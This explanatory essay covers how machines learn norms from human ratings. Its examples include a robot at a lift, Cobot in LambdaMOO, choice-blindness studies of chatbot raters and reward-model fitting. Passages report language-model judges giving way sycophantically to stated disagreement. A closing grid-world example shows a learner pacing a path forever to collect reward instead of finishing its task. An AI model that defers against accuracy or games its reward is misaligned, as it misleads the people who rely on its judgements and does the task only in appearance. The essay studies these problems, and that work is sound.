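# Teaching Norms by Human Feedback: Why Simple Ratings Can Teach the Wrong Norm

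## Norms, preferences and ratings

In learning from human feedback, people judge what a machine does and an algorithm adjusts the machine to earn better judgements. Engineers use it for robots and, on a much larger scale, for the language models behind chatbots. The person who judges is the rater, and the judgement (a score, a thumbs-up, a word of praise) is evaluative feedback. The method appeals to designers because almost anyone can recognise a breach of the rules of decent conduct, even though hardly anyone can write those rules out in full. Its weakness is that each rating covers one person's judgement of one act in one situation, while the designers want the machine to follow a rule that belongs to a whole community and covers every situation of a kind. The machine has to infer that rule from the ratings, and it can infer the wrong one even when every rater is honest.

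### The robot at the lift

A delivery robot taking a package upstairs from a mailroom finds a person already at the lift. The two cannot ride together for safety reasons, according to the Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?* The initiative, a think tank that tries to involve users, companies, policymakers and academics in decisions about robot design, put the case to eight people in an online pilot survey. Its co-founder AJung Moon described the survey in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014).

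The robot had four options. It could yield and wait for the next lift. It could stand there and do nothing. It could refuse to yield, announce that it had urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the lift. Or it could start a conversation by saying that its errand was urgent and asking whether the person was in a hurry. The team varied three things: whether the person had empty hands, carried something heavy or sat in a wheelchair; whether the person was waiting outside or already in the lift; and whether the mail was urgent. This gave 12 situations (3 × 2 × 2), and respondents ranked the four behaviours by appropriateness in each.

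As a group, the respondents ranked asking first and doing nothing last when the mail was urgent. When it was ordinary, they ranked yielding first and refusing to yield last. Neither the person's load nor the person's location changed the top or bottom choice, which is a little surprising, since the designers presumably expected both to matter. This may partly be because asking lets the person decide, and mention the wheelchair or the heavy box. Moon similarly concluded that robots may need the ability to negotiate more than they need a fixed set of principles.

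Eight respondents are enough to demonstrate a method but far too few to establish what the public thinks. Robohub also reports only which behaviours won and lost, not the margins, so readers cannot tell a five-to-three split from a unanimous verdict.

The team then used the rankings to train a learning algorithm. It tried out behaviours in each situation and received its largest positive reward for the behaviour respondents had ranked most appropriate and its largest negative reward for the one ranked least appropriate. Training continued until the algorithm reliably chose the top-ranked behaviour. The finished program ran on a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. It matched the scene in front of the robot to the closest of the twelve situations and carried out the top-ranked behaviour for that situation.

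The Open Roboethics initiative describes this as feeding the stakeholders' moral and social norms into the robot's design. Moon writes of norms in one sentence and people's preferences in the next. Norms and preferences are different things, and a learner that confuses them will make predictable mistakes.

### What makes something a norm

A norm is a standard, shared in a community, for what should or may be done in a given kind of situation. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) more strictly defines a norm as an instruction to perform (or not to perform) an action in a context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and also demand that others follow it. The paper calls the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. While a community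 is changing, people may keep demanding that others follow a norm after most have stopped following it. Almost everyone may also follow a norm that nobody strongly demands, simply because following it benefits them.

The demand that others comply separates a norm from a preference, which is one person's ranking of one option above another. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people put milk in their coffee, but no one insists that others do, so it is only a widespread preference. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Values such as fairness and dignity apply to so many actions and settings that they don't settle whether a robot should get into a particular lift.

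By this definition, the lift survey's results are closer to a proposed norm than to a record of an existing one. The respondents did rank appropriateness, which is closer to what people demand than to what they like. But in the early 2010s hardly anyone had encountered a delivery robot at a lift, so there was no common practice to support a norm. The respondents were probably extending norms between people (wait your turn, make room for a wheelchair, let an emergency through) to robots, which was sensible.

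In a later online study of the same scene, Babel et al. (2024) showed 335 people a delivery robot beside a lift too small to share. The robot either appealed for priority or commanded people to give way, and the study measured acceptance and compliance instead. Compliance is not direct evidence of a norm, because someone can step aside for a robot and still think it should have waited.

### What a learner has to capture

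Norms depend heavily on context. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report an experiment in which 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a boardroom and a jogging path, and typed what one is allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. The researchers took the seven most frequent answers of each type for each scene. Among these answers, 95% of the things one is supposed to do came up for only one scene, as did 84% of the things one is allowed to do.

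These figures probably overstate the case somewhat. People type what a scene brings to mind, and nobody looking at a library writes "do not hit anyone", though that norm holds there too. A second experiment partly addresses this problem by having 360 people judge a list of 14 actions for each scene, half of them taken from other scenes. They judged walking about acceptable in the library but hardly acceptable in the boardroom, so a learner has to know which setting it is in to judge the same action correctly.

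Norms also vary in strength. English terms for prescriptions range from "suggested" to "required", and those for prohibitions range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on the order of the terms in each range. Strength matters most when norms conflict. A robot carrying an urgent package with a wheelchair user in front of it may be unable to both deliver promptly and give way. If it has stored each norm only as a "yes", it has no basis for choosing between them, because it has no record of which breach is worse.

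Norms also differ in how widely people share them. In the preliminary research that Malle and colleagues describe, agreement on the most widely shared norm for a scene was 94%, while agreement on the eighth most widely shared was only 21%. People can also be mistaken about how widely their neighbours share a norm.

One way to represent norms is to give each pairing of action and context a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 means optional and 1 means prescribed, with an interval around it to show how uncertain the number is. Sarathy and colleagues instead attach an interval to each separate claim about a norm. In their made-up library example, the claim that one must be quiet gets an interval from 0.9 to 1, and the claim that talking is forbidden gets 0.3 to 0.6. The middle of the interval shows how far the norm seems to hold, and a wide interval means that the learner has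 little evidence either way.

Approval reveals much less about norms than disapproval does. When people scold a queue-jumper, they reveal a prohibition, and the harshness of the scolding indicates its strength. But as Malle and colleagues observe, people seldom praise anyone for merely meeting a norm. They save praise for conduct that exceeds it. On a rating form, people must score both kinds of conduct, but a high score is still ambiguous. Five stars for a robot that yields could mean that it did what everyone must do, or that it did something generous that nobody could have required.

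### From comparisons to a reward

The lift robot learned from a table of twelve answers. A language model is used in more situations than a table could list, so its developers train a second program to predict how people would judge behaviour that no rater has seen. The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps in outline.

1. Developers start with a model that already behaves passably, usually one that they have trained on a great deal of text and then on examples of good answers.
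2. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. This judgement is a preference comparison.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to any behaviour in its situation, so that the numbers reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the original model, by trial and error, towards behaviour with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point.

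In the fourth step, the reward model replaces the raters, so any errors it makes in predicting their judgements become part of the training target.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model scores asking (A) at 1.2 and yielding (B) at 0.4 on an urgent run (these numbers are invented). Then r(B) − r(A) is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability is 1/1.45, or 0.69. The model therefore predicts that roughly seven raters in ten will prefer asking. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5.

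Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. If six of eight raters chose asking over yielding, the best-fitting gap is the one that gives a probability of 0.75, which is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Training would therefore push the two scores further apart. If seven of the eight also prefer yielding to doing nothing, the gap between those two scores should be ln 7, or about 1.95. The gaps add up to 3.04, so the formula predicts that 95% of raters would prefer asking to doing nothing, although no one has compared that pair. Developers like this method because it can score every option from a modest number of comparisons.

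A drawback of the scores is that they have no zero point. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores. A comparison between two forbidden acts therefore still produces a winner, and the gap doesn't show that the winner is forbidden. The gap also combines the strength of the raters' judgments with their level of agreement. If six out of eight raters find yielding marginally worse, the gap is the same as if six out of eight find it outrageous, though Malle and colleagues would record the two cases with different demand values.

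### Three places where a norm can get lost

Even before the rater gives a rating, their judgement may not reflect a community norm. The community may have no settled norm, as with robots in lifts. If there is one, the rater may not know it or may answer from personal taste. A respondent who dislikes talking to machines could rank asking low without believing that robots ought to keep quiet. The judgement can also shift with the rater's circumstances and the conversation around the rating.

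The next loss occurs when a judgement is turned into a training signal, because people can think more than a rating form lets them record. In the lift survey, when the robot had urgent mail, doing nothing ranked last in every situation, even when a wheelchair user was already inside the lift, so telling this person to get out ranked above standing still. Respondents may have preferred that, or they may equally have found both options unacceptable. But a ranking has only one last place, so the robot received the largest penalty in training for standing still.

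The remaining gap is between the ratings and the general norm the learner infers from them. Half of the twelve situations involved urgent mail. If the team had left urgency out, the data would have shown asking win six times and yielding win six times, with nothing to explain the difference. Even when the right variables are recorded, different norms can fit the same ratings. If the robot used the same words on ordinary errands, then refusing to yield also meant lying about the mail, and its last place would fit a norm against lying as well as one against pushing in.

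Malle and colleagues add that learners trained on reward or observed behaviour acquire no representation of a norm. They learn a best action for a context, which may reflect a desire or a habit instead, and they cannot state what they have learned or notice that two norms conflict. The PR2, for example, matches what it encounters to the closest of twelve known situations, none of which includes a paramedic with a stretcher. It might treat the paramedic as a person with something heavy to carry and, if its mail was urgent, ask whether the paramedic was in a hurry.

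## Collecting ratings: how setting and conversation change what people approve

In two of its four options, the lift robot mostly talks, and in both it tells the person that its errand is urgent. People who took the lift survey learned from it whether the mail was urgent. A bystander at a real lift would have only the robot's claim to go on, and would judge the robot after hearing it.

Most rating happens after the machine has said something, with other people around, and in response to a question worded in a particular way. Earlier scores may also be on the screen. Any of these can change a rater's judgement before it is recorded, and a learner that receives only the score cannot detect the change.

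### When the robot speaks first

A robot that takes spoken orders often has to ask which of two things the speaker means. In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams noticed that existing software asks such questions as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before it checks whether the robot should obey the order. If someone told such a robot to punch Sean and there were two Seans, it would ask which one. A separate moral-reasoning component might stop it from punching anyone, but the robot asks its question before that component runs, and a listener will reasonably conclude that it is willing to punch one of them.

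The two researchers tested whether this kind of question also changes what listeners themselves consider permissible. They recruited 60 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped two who failed an attention check. Participants first watched a short video in which a man asks Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, whether a colleague's experiment is still running. Pepper replies that it has been running all night and points to one of two computers, so viewers knew that the computers mattered. Participants then answered two questions on a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible): whether the robot would believe it morally permissible to knock over one of the computers, and whether they themselves believed it would be permissible for the robot to do so.

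In a second video, half the participants saw the man ask Pepper to inspect the computer, and Pepper ask whether he meant the one on the left or the right. The other half saw the same exchange with "knock over" in place of "inspect". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

Before the second video, participants were firmly against knocking anything over. Their average rating of their own view was between 1.8 and 2.6, and their average guess about the robot's view was between 2.4 and 3.4. These are 95% credible intervals, meaning that the true average has a 95% probability of being in the range, given the data and the model. After the video, ratings on both questions had risen by about one standard deviation more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group, with 95% intervals from roughly 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of that size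 large. For people's own view, the data were about 310 times as probable if the groups differed as if they did not. Earlier experiments in which people only read such dialogues had found a shift in the same direction.

The size of the effect is clearer than its cause. In the "knock over" video, a human calmly asks for a computer to be knocked over, and Jackson and Williams concede that this request, rather than Pepper's reply, may have changed the ratings. A third group that saw the request followed by silence or a refusal would have separated the two effects. Jackson and Williams also concede that participants may have become used to the idea of knocking over a computer.

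The norm also may not have weakened. Some viewers may have inferred that the computers were unimportant, or that the robot's maker had a good reason for letting it knock them over. A viewer who now thinks the computer is scrap is applying the same norm to a different context. The researchers list these possibilities as questions for later interviews. Ratings would rise in either case, so someone collecting only ratings could not tell whether the norm had changed.

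The wording of the question also limits what the ratings show, because participants said what was permissible *for the robot*. Jackson and Williams start from earlier findings that people morally judge and blame robots in much the same way as other people, but they did not ask whether a lab assistant could knock the computer over. Someone could consistently relax the rule for Pepper and keep it for the staff. Ratings of a robot's conduct are primarily evidence about norms for robots, and a designer who wants to use them as evidence about norms for people needs to ask a separate question about people.

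The obvious fix is to run the moral check before the robot asks anything. In the doctoral dissertation *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) presents an algorithm and reports that it fixes the problem. In the evaluation, people rated how intelligent the robot seemed, how appropriate its reaction was and, again, how permissible it would be to comply. The earlier paper proposes that the robot respond instead with questions that draw attention to the norm ("Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"), plain refusals or rebukes. Jackson also reports evidence that designers should match the politeness of a refusal to the seriousness of what the robot is refusing to do.

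For a robot at work, all of these are better than asking "left or right?", but they don't make the robot neutral. If a robot says that it cannot damage laboratory equipment and then asks for a rating, it has already told the rater which answer is right, so the score partly reflects what the robot said. This is a problem even when the robot is correct, because the designer will read the score as independent confirmation.

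### An audience that gets bored

Cobot was a program connected to LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual mansion where several hundred people met to chat. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, programmed it to choose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could propose a topic, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, start a "roll call" (a local game in which people say they share a complaint) or keep quiet. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. The program also counted gestures that users already made to each other, such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. It attributed all feedback to the last action it had taken unprompted.

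Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions, and users responded to 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 people who gave feedback, 218 responded 20 times or fewer and 15 responded at least 50 times. One user, whom the researchers call User M, responded 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

The average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations other than failed learning, which an engineer would normally infer from such a fall. One is that LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by August. The other is that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger, since the first rests mostly on the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO. User M clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot came to choose them 99% of the time for M. User S liked social commentary,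 and Cobot chose it 38% of the time for S, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random. Both users gave less and less feedback as Cobot's behaviour came to match their tastes.

So a missing rating can come from a user who is satisfied, bored or away. An average of ratings over time reflects both the quality of the behaviour and how willing people still are to comment on it.

Feedback also declines outside chat rooms. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) discuss several earlier studies of TAMER, a method for training software through a person's button presses. They note that trainers in these studies gave a lot of feedback early and very little later. One team tried making the software behave worse whenever feedback slowed down. The trainers then gave more feedback, but the software ended up performing less well.

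How people think their feedback will be used affects the feedback they give. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a character in a Mario game by pressing keys, and told some of them that their facial expressions would also count as feedback. The software learned only from the keys, but these people exaggerated their expressions, which made it easier to predict from their faces which key they were pressing. Competition between trainers also made their faces more expressive.

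Cobot's users also judged the same action differently in different circumstances. User O especially disliked roll calls when there had just been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different things from it there than in the crowded Living Room. Isbell and colleagues could find these patterns because the program stored the room, the level of activity and the recent roll calls with each action. Without those records, User O's judgements of roll calls would have looked inconsistent. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but isn't recorded with it, and it causes further trouble when a developer pools many people's ratings.

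Some users may have rewarded Cobot for reasons unrelated to its conduct. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes users competing for a higher place on Cobot's list of favourite playmates, which ranked people by how much they interacted with it. If a user hugged Cobot to climb the list, the program could have counted the hug as approval of whatever it had last done. A user could also reward a witty reply and have the credit go to an unrelated roll call. Isbell and colleagues treat such misdirected rewards as noise. But hugs given to climb the list would all count as approval, so they would not average out as random noise does.

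### Following the others

People who had been ignoring Cobot started to interact with it when they saw others doing so. If people also copy each other's ratings, counting those ratings becomes misleading. If seven of eight raters see the first one's score and go along with it, they may add almost no evidence, but a reward model fitted to their choices would treat all eight ratings alike, as if each person had judged the robot independently.

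Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, studied a small version of this problem in which the other raters were robots. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces. In each of 21 rounds, the participant looked at a set of pictures and chose which of two words described it better. The robots then announced their choices, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

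The researchers also made one robot appear to understand human values. Between blocks of the task, both robots described pictures aloud. One related the pictures to human experience, saying, for example, how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, while the other mentioned only visual features such as pastel colours. Later, 14 of the 17 participants identified the first robot as the more value-aware.

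Participants changed their answers in 22.7% of the rounds in which both robots disagreed with them, or 15 of 66 rounds going by the published percentages. When only the value-aware robot disagreed, they changed 3 answers in about 106 rounds, and when only the other robot disagreed, 1 in about 98. The value-aware robot therefore had no detectable extra influence, although participants rated it as more loyal. People nearly always kept their answer when one robot agreed with them.

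These numbers come from a task designed to leave people undecided. The researchers had first surveyed 65 volunteers to find picture sets that both words fitted about equally well, so participants had little reason not to change an answer. Nobody ran the same task with human companions, so we don't know whether robots influence people more or less than other people do. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether adults conform to groups of robots at all, and Pusceddu and colleagues name age and the ambiguity of the task as possible reasons. Participants may also have made some of the 15 changes out of politeness.

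A rater can be right to follow the others. Norms are shared, so a rater who learns that everyone else objects to a robot's conduct has evidence that the conduct breaks a norm. This would be a good reason to let raters talk to each other, if the collector could later distinguish what they thought before talking from what they said afterwards.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Psychologists have long suspected that people sometimes have less of a judgement than they believe, so a rater may not have a settled view for the setting or conversation to influence. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose between photographs of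 faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many went on to explain why they had preferred the face they were handed. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the trick to the kind of comparison developers use to build reward models. Wu recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with human judgements of which answer was better. After some of their choices, participants had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only the answer they had selected. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

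Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the rejected answer instead, which called Lucifer a planet, the same participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu's breakdown of the 200 explanations suggests that raters' preferences are partly real and partly made up to meet the page's requirements.

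| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In the largest group of explanations with identifiable content, participants gave reasons for their real choice while looking at the substituted text. They had missed or ignored the swap but still remembered something they valued in the first answer. Participants clearly adopted the substitute in only about a fifth of the explanations. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people notice a swap and say nothing, perhaps because they take it for a glitch.

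The task also tested memory, because the page had no label and did not show the two answers side by side, and participants had only just read both texts for the first time. The answers may often have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the collection's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Someone who misses a swap between two mediocre paragraphs might still notice one between yielding to a wheelchair user and ordering them out of the lift. In earlier work on moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps at the time, which is still low but well above 9%.

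Wu's result does not mean that 91% of training labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation the platform stores the rater's click and no one swaps anything. Testing whether those clicks are stable would require showing the same pairs to the same people again, which Wu leaves for later work. The experiment does undermine the common safeguard of asking raters for written reasons. Explanations of unnoticed swaps matched genuine ones in length and timing, so a reviewer could not use either to pick out the bad ones.

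Many developers now save money by replacing human raters with language models, which have different weaknesses. Wu had fifteen models compare 200 pairs of answers and give reasons, then calmly and falsely told each model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. Each model's earlier reply was still in the conversation, so it could have caught the false claim by rereading. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons in the first turn, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the false claim almost every time. The paper's abstract mentions only the rise to over 50%, which makes the weakness sound more general than it was.

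Open disagreement worked far better than misinformation. Wu correctly restated the model's choice, said the other answer was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model then gave way 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. Giving way like this is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, though some deference is defensible when the two answers are nearly equal. The fifteen models include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer judges.

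### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and fitting reward models to the result. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between better and worse answers for a small model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required swapping 32.6%. Accuracy, meaning how often the model gives the higher score to the answer labeled as better, changed little. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

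The Bradley–Terry formula makes this pattern unsurprising. If a share P of raters prefers asking to yielding, and someone swaps a random share s of the labels, the share that appears to prefer asking becomes

P′ = (1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

In the earlier example, where six of eight raters chose asking, P is 0.75 and the gap between the scores is 1.10. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers P′ to 0.70 and the gap to 0.85. Swapping 30% lowers them to 0.60 and 0.41. Asking keeps the higher score until s reaches one half, where the gap is zero. Accuracy measures only which option scores higher, so it captures almost none of this shrinkage. The gap matters when learning norms because enough random error in the labels will make a strong prohibition look like a mild preference.

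Influences on raters are seldom random, and those that consistently favor one option do more harm than random ones. If the robot's plea about its urgent mail persuades three people who would otherwise have preferred yielding, three votes move from yielding to asking, which can reverse the result in a panel of eight. The reward model will then fit the reversed ranking with high confidence, and a test set collected in the same way will confirm it.

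Wu shows a similar effect when errors are concentrated in particular pairs. Swapping the 30% of pairs on which the model's scores were closest reversed 40% of the small model's verdicts, compared with 23% for swapping the clearest pairs. The language-model judges also accepted a false account of their choice most readily on close calls.

In a final test, a text generator wrote 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu used the damaged reward models to pick the best. Wu measured the quality of the picks with an undamaged reward model, not human judgement. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, which was inevitable because such labels contain no information about which answer is better. But the damaged models' own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 4 whatever the scores measure,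 so a developer who watched only those scores would think the answers were steadily improving. Wu notes that production reward models are much larger than the two in the study and may tolerate more error.

### The same person, asked twice

Wu's experiment did not repeat questions. For *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing collections of ratings for cases in which one person had judged the same or very similar material more than once. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of repeat ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, as did 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

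One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These ratings probably don't reflect a settled view, since it is hard to have one about a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give a rating. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, another participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Other odd ratings are measurement errors, as when a person did not read the answer. The ratings left after ruling out these three explanations are the best candidates for genuine preferences.

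Of the 44 exact repeats in PRISM whose scores differed by 15 points or more, the researchers attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

Wording changed some ratings in PluriHarms. Two prompts asked in different technical language for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 for harm and the second 0. The comparison covered only three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, but most ratings changed little. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

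In the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. If inconsistency were only noise around a shared view, the two groups should have had about the same average.

The filtered majority may still not be the correct one. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale. Removing anybody from a small panel will also change the result of some close votes. The filter removes a disproportionate number of lenient people, some of whom may hold a real, more permissive norm but apply it unevenly. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. Background and personality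 hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a collector cannot solve the problem by selecting raters on those traits.

Two raters can each pass every repetition test and still be answering different questions if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. An inconsistent rater may still have a preference. Someone who picks A over B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as reasonable to train on. But a model should not learn the variation that comes from the wording of the form or the order of the options.

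### What a collector can decide

Someone planning to collect ratings of the lift robot can settle much of this in advance, starting with what raters see. A silent clip keeps the robot's plea from influencing their judgement, but the robot will talk in service, and its speech is part of what raters are meant to assess. Randomly assigning raters to versions with and without the speech would show how much the words affect the ratings. Adding a version with a human courier in the robot's place would show whether people hold the robot and the courier to the same rule.

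If the robot must speak before the rating, it should say the same words to everyone and not explain why it was right. Questions the software generates automatically need particular care, since Pepper's "left or right?" would have looked harmless to the programmer who wrote the routine.

Raters should give their own answers before they see other people's scores. If the collector wants discussion, the procedure used in Ghent can serve as a model. Participants answered before the robots spoke and again afterwards. Pusceddu and colleagues could tell who had changed their mind only because the software saved both answers.

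The form should also let people decline. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey researchers find that answers shift dramatically once "don't know" is an option, and a rater at the lift may need "neither is acceptable" just as much. Repeating a small share of the items, some in new words, takes little effort compared with repeating them all, and putting them to the same people months later would test whether a judgement lasts. Wu's suggestion that raters state their criteria before they choose sounds sensible, but nobody in that study tried it.

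Finally, collectors have to decide what to store with each score. They need to record at least what the robot said, who else was present, the order of the options, the exact wording of the question and whether the rater had seen other ratings. They also need to record silence separately from a neutral score, because User M's silence meant that Cobot was doing well. Collectors have to choose these fields before they know which ones will matter. Isbell and colleagues could work out what annoyed User O only because their program already tracked whether somebody had just held a roll call.

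## Choosing how the learner reads a rating

Even when ratings are collected well, the learner needs a rule for turning them into changes in behaviour. Suppose the robot gave way at the lift, a bystander who had seen nobody else's score pressed the approval button, and the software stored +1 along with the scene and the wording of the question. The learner could treat that +1 as a reward to collect as often as possible, an estimate of how good giving way is, a vote that giving way was correct, or a sign that the robot did better than usual. Researchers have built learners on all four readings, and the same ratings can train them to behave differently.

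### Four formulas for one number

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, treats feedback as payment. For every action a in every situation s it stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates all the reward that will follow from taking that action and then choosing the best actions afterwards. When the learner receives feedback f and arrives in a new situation s′, it updates the number:

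new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (f + γ × highest Q in s′)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps later is worth 81%. An action can therefore get a high Q purely because of the later rewards it leads to. Any algorithm that treats feedback as a quantity to collect is a reward-maximizing learner.

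TAMER, the button-press method that trainers used less and less as their software improved, does not consider future scores when choosing an action. It fits a function H(s, a) to the trainer's scores by minimising squared error, then takes the action with the highest H. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that this assumes the trainer has an ideal course of behaviour in mind and has already looked ahead, so the score covers both the action and its consequences.

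Policy shaping counts votes. If Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that an action has received in a situation, and C is the probability that any one vote is correct, then

P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.8, one net approval gives a probability of 0.80 and two give 0.94. With C at 0.5, the votes carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many come in. The method ignores the size of the score, so warm thanks and a grudging nod count the same. Zhang and colleagues classify this method as feedback as reward, which seems wrong. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes it as treating feedback as probabilistic evidence, which fits the formula better.

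MacGlashan and colleagues prefer a different reading, in which feedback compares an action with what the learner currently does. Their algorithm, COACH, assumes that the trainer's score follows the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value the learner can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now. Suppose a teacher values the lift robot's options at 0 for refusing to yield, 0.6 for asking and 1 for yielding (the numbers are invented). While the robot always refuses, V(s) is 0 and asking earns a rating of +0.6. Once the robot always yields, V(s) is 1 and asking earns −0.4. The rating for asking in the same situation has gone from positive to negative, though the teacher's values have not changed.

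Given one rating of each kind, TAMER would average them to +0.1, while policy shaping would learn nothing from them because the approval and disapproval cancel out. COACH would use both, making the action more likely in proportion to positive feedback and less likely in proportion to negative feedback. Zero feedback leaves the behaviour unchanged.

### Walking back and forth forever

If a learner makes a single choice and then stops, it behaves the same whether it treats feedback as a reward or as a signal of correctness. The two readings lead to different behaviour when the learner takes a series of actions and can return to where it started. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference with a small task. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles and should reach a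 house at the top right. A garden covers the four tiles at the bottom right, and a path runs up the left side and along the top. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

Suppose a teacher gives +0.5 for every step onto a path tile and +1 for entering the house. With a discount of 0.9, the correct route is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1 ≈ 2.08

But the dog could also walk back and forth along the path and never go in. That earns 0.5 on every step, which adds up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A reward-maximizing learner that reads the teacher's incentives correctly will pace the path forever.

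A positive reward cycle is a loop that returns to its start with a net gain, and so yields more reward than finishing the task. On the last path tile, the dog chooses between a reward of 1 now and 0.5 on every step from then on, so pacing yields more at any discount above 0.5, not only at 0.9. To get the dog indoors at 0.9, the teacher would have to raise the reward for the house above 5 or punish steps in the wrong direction.

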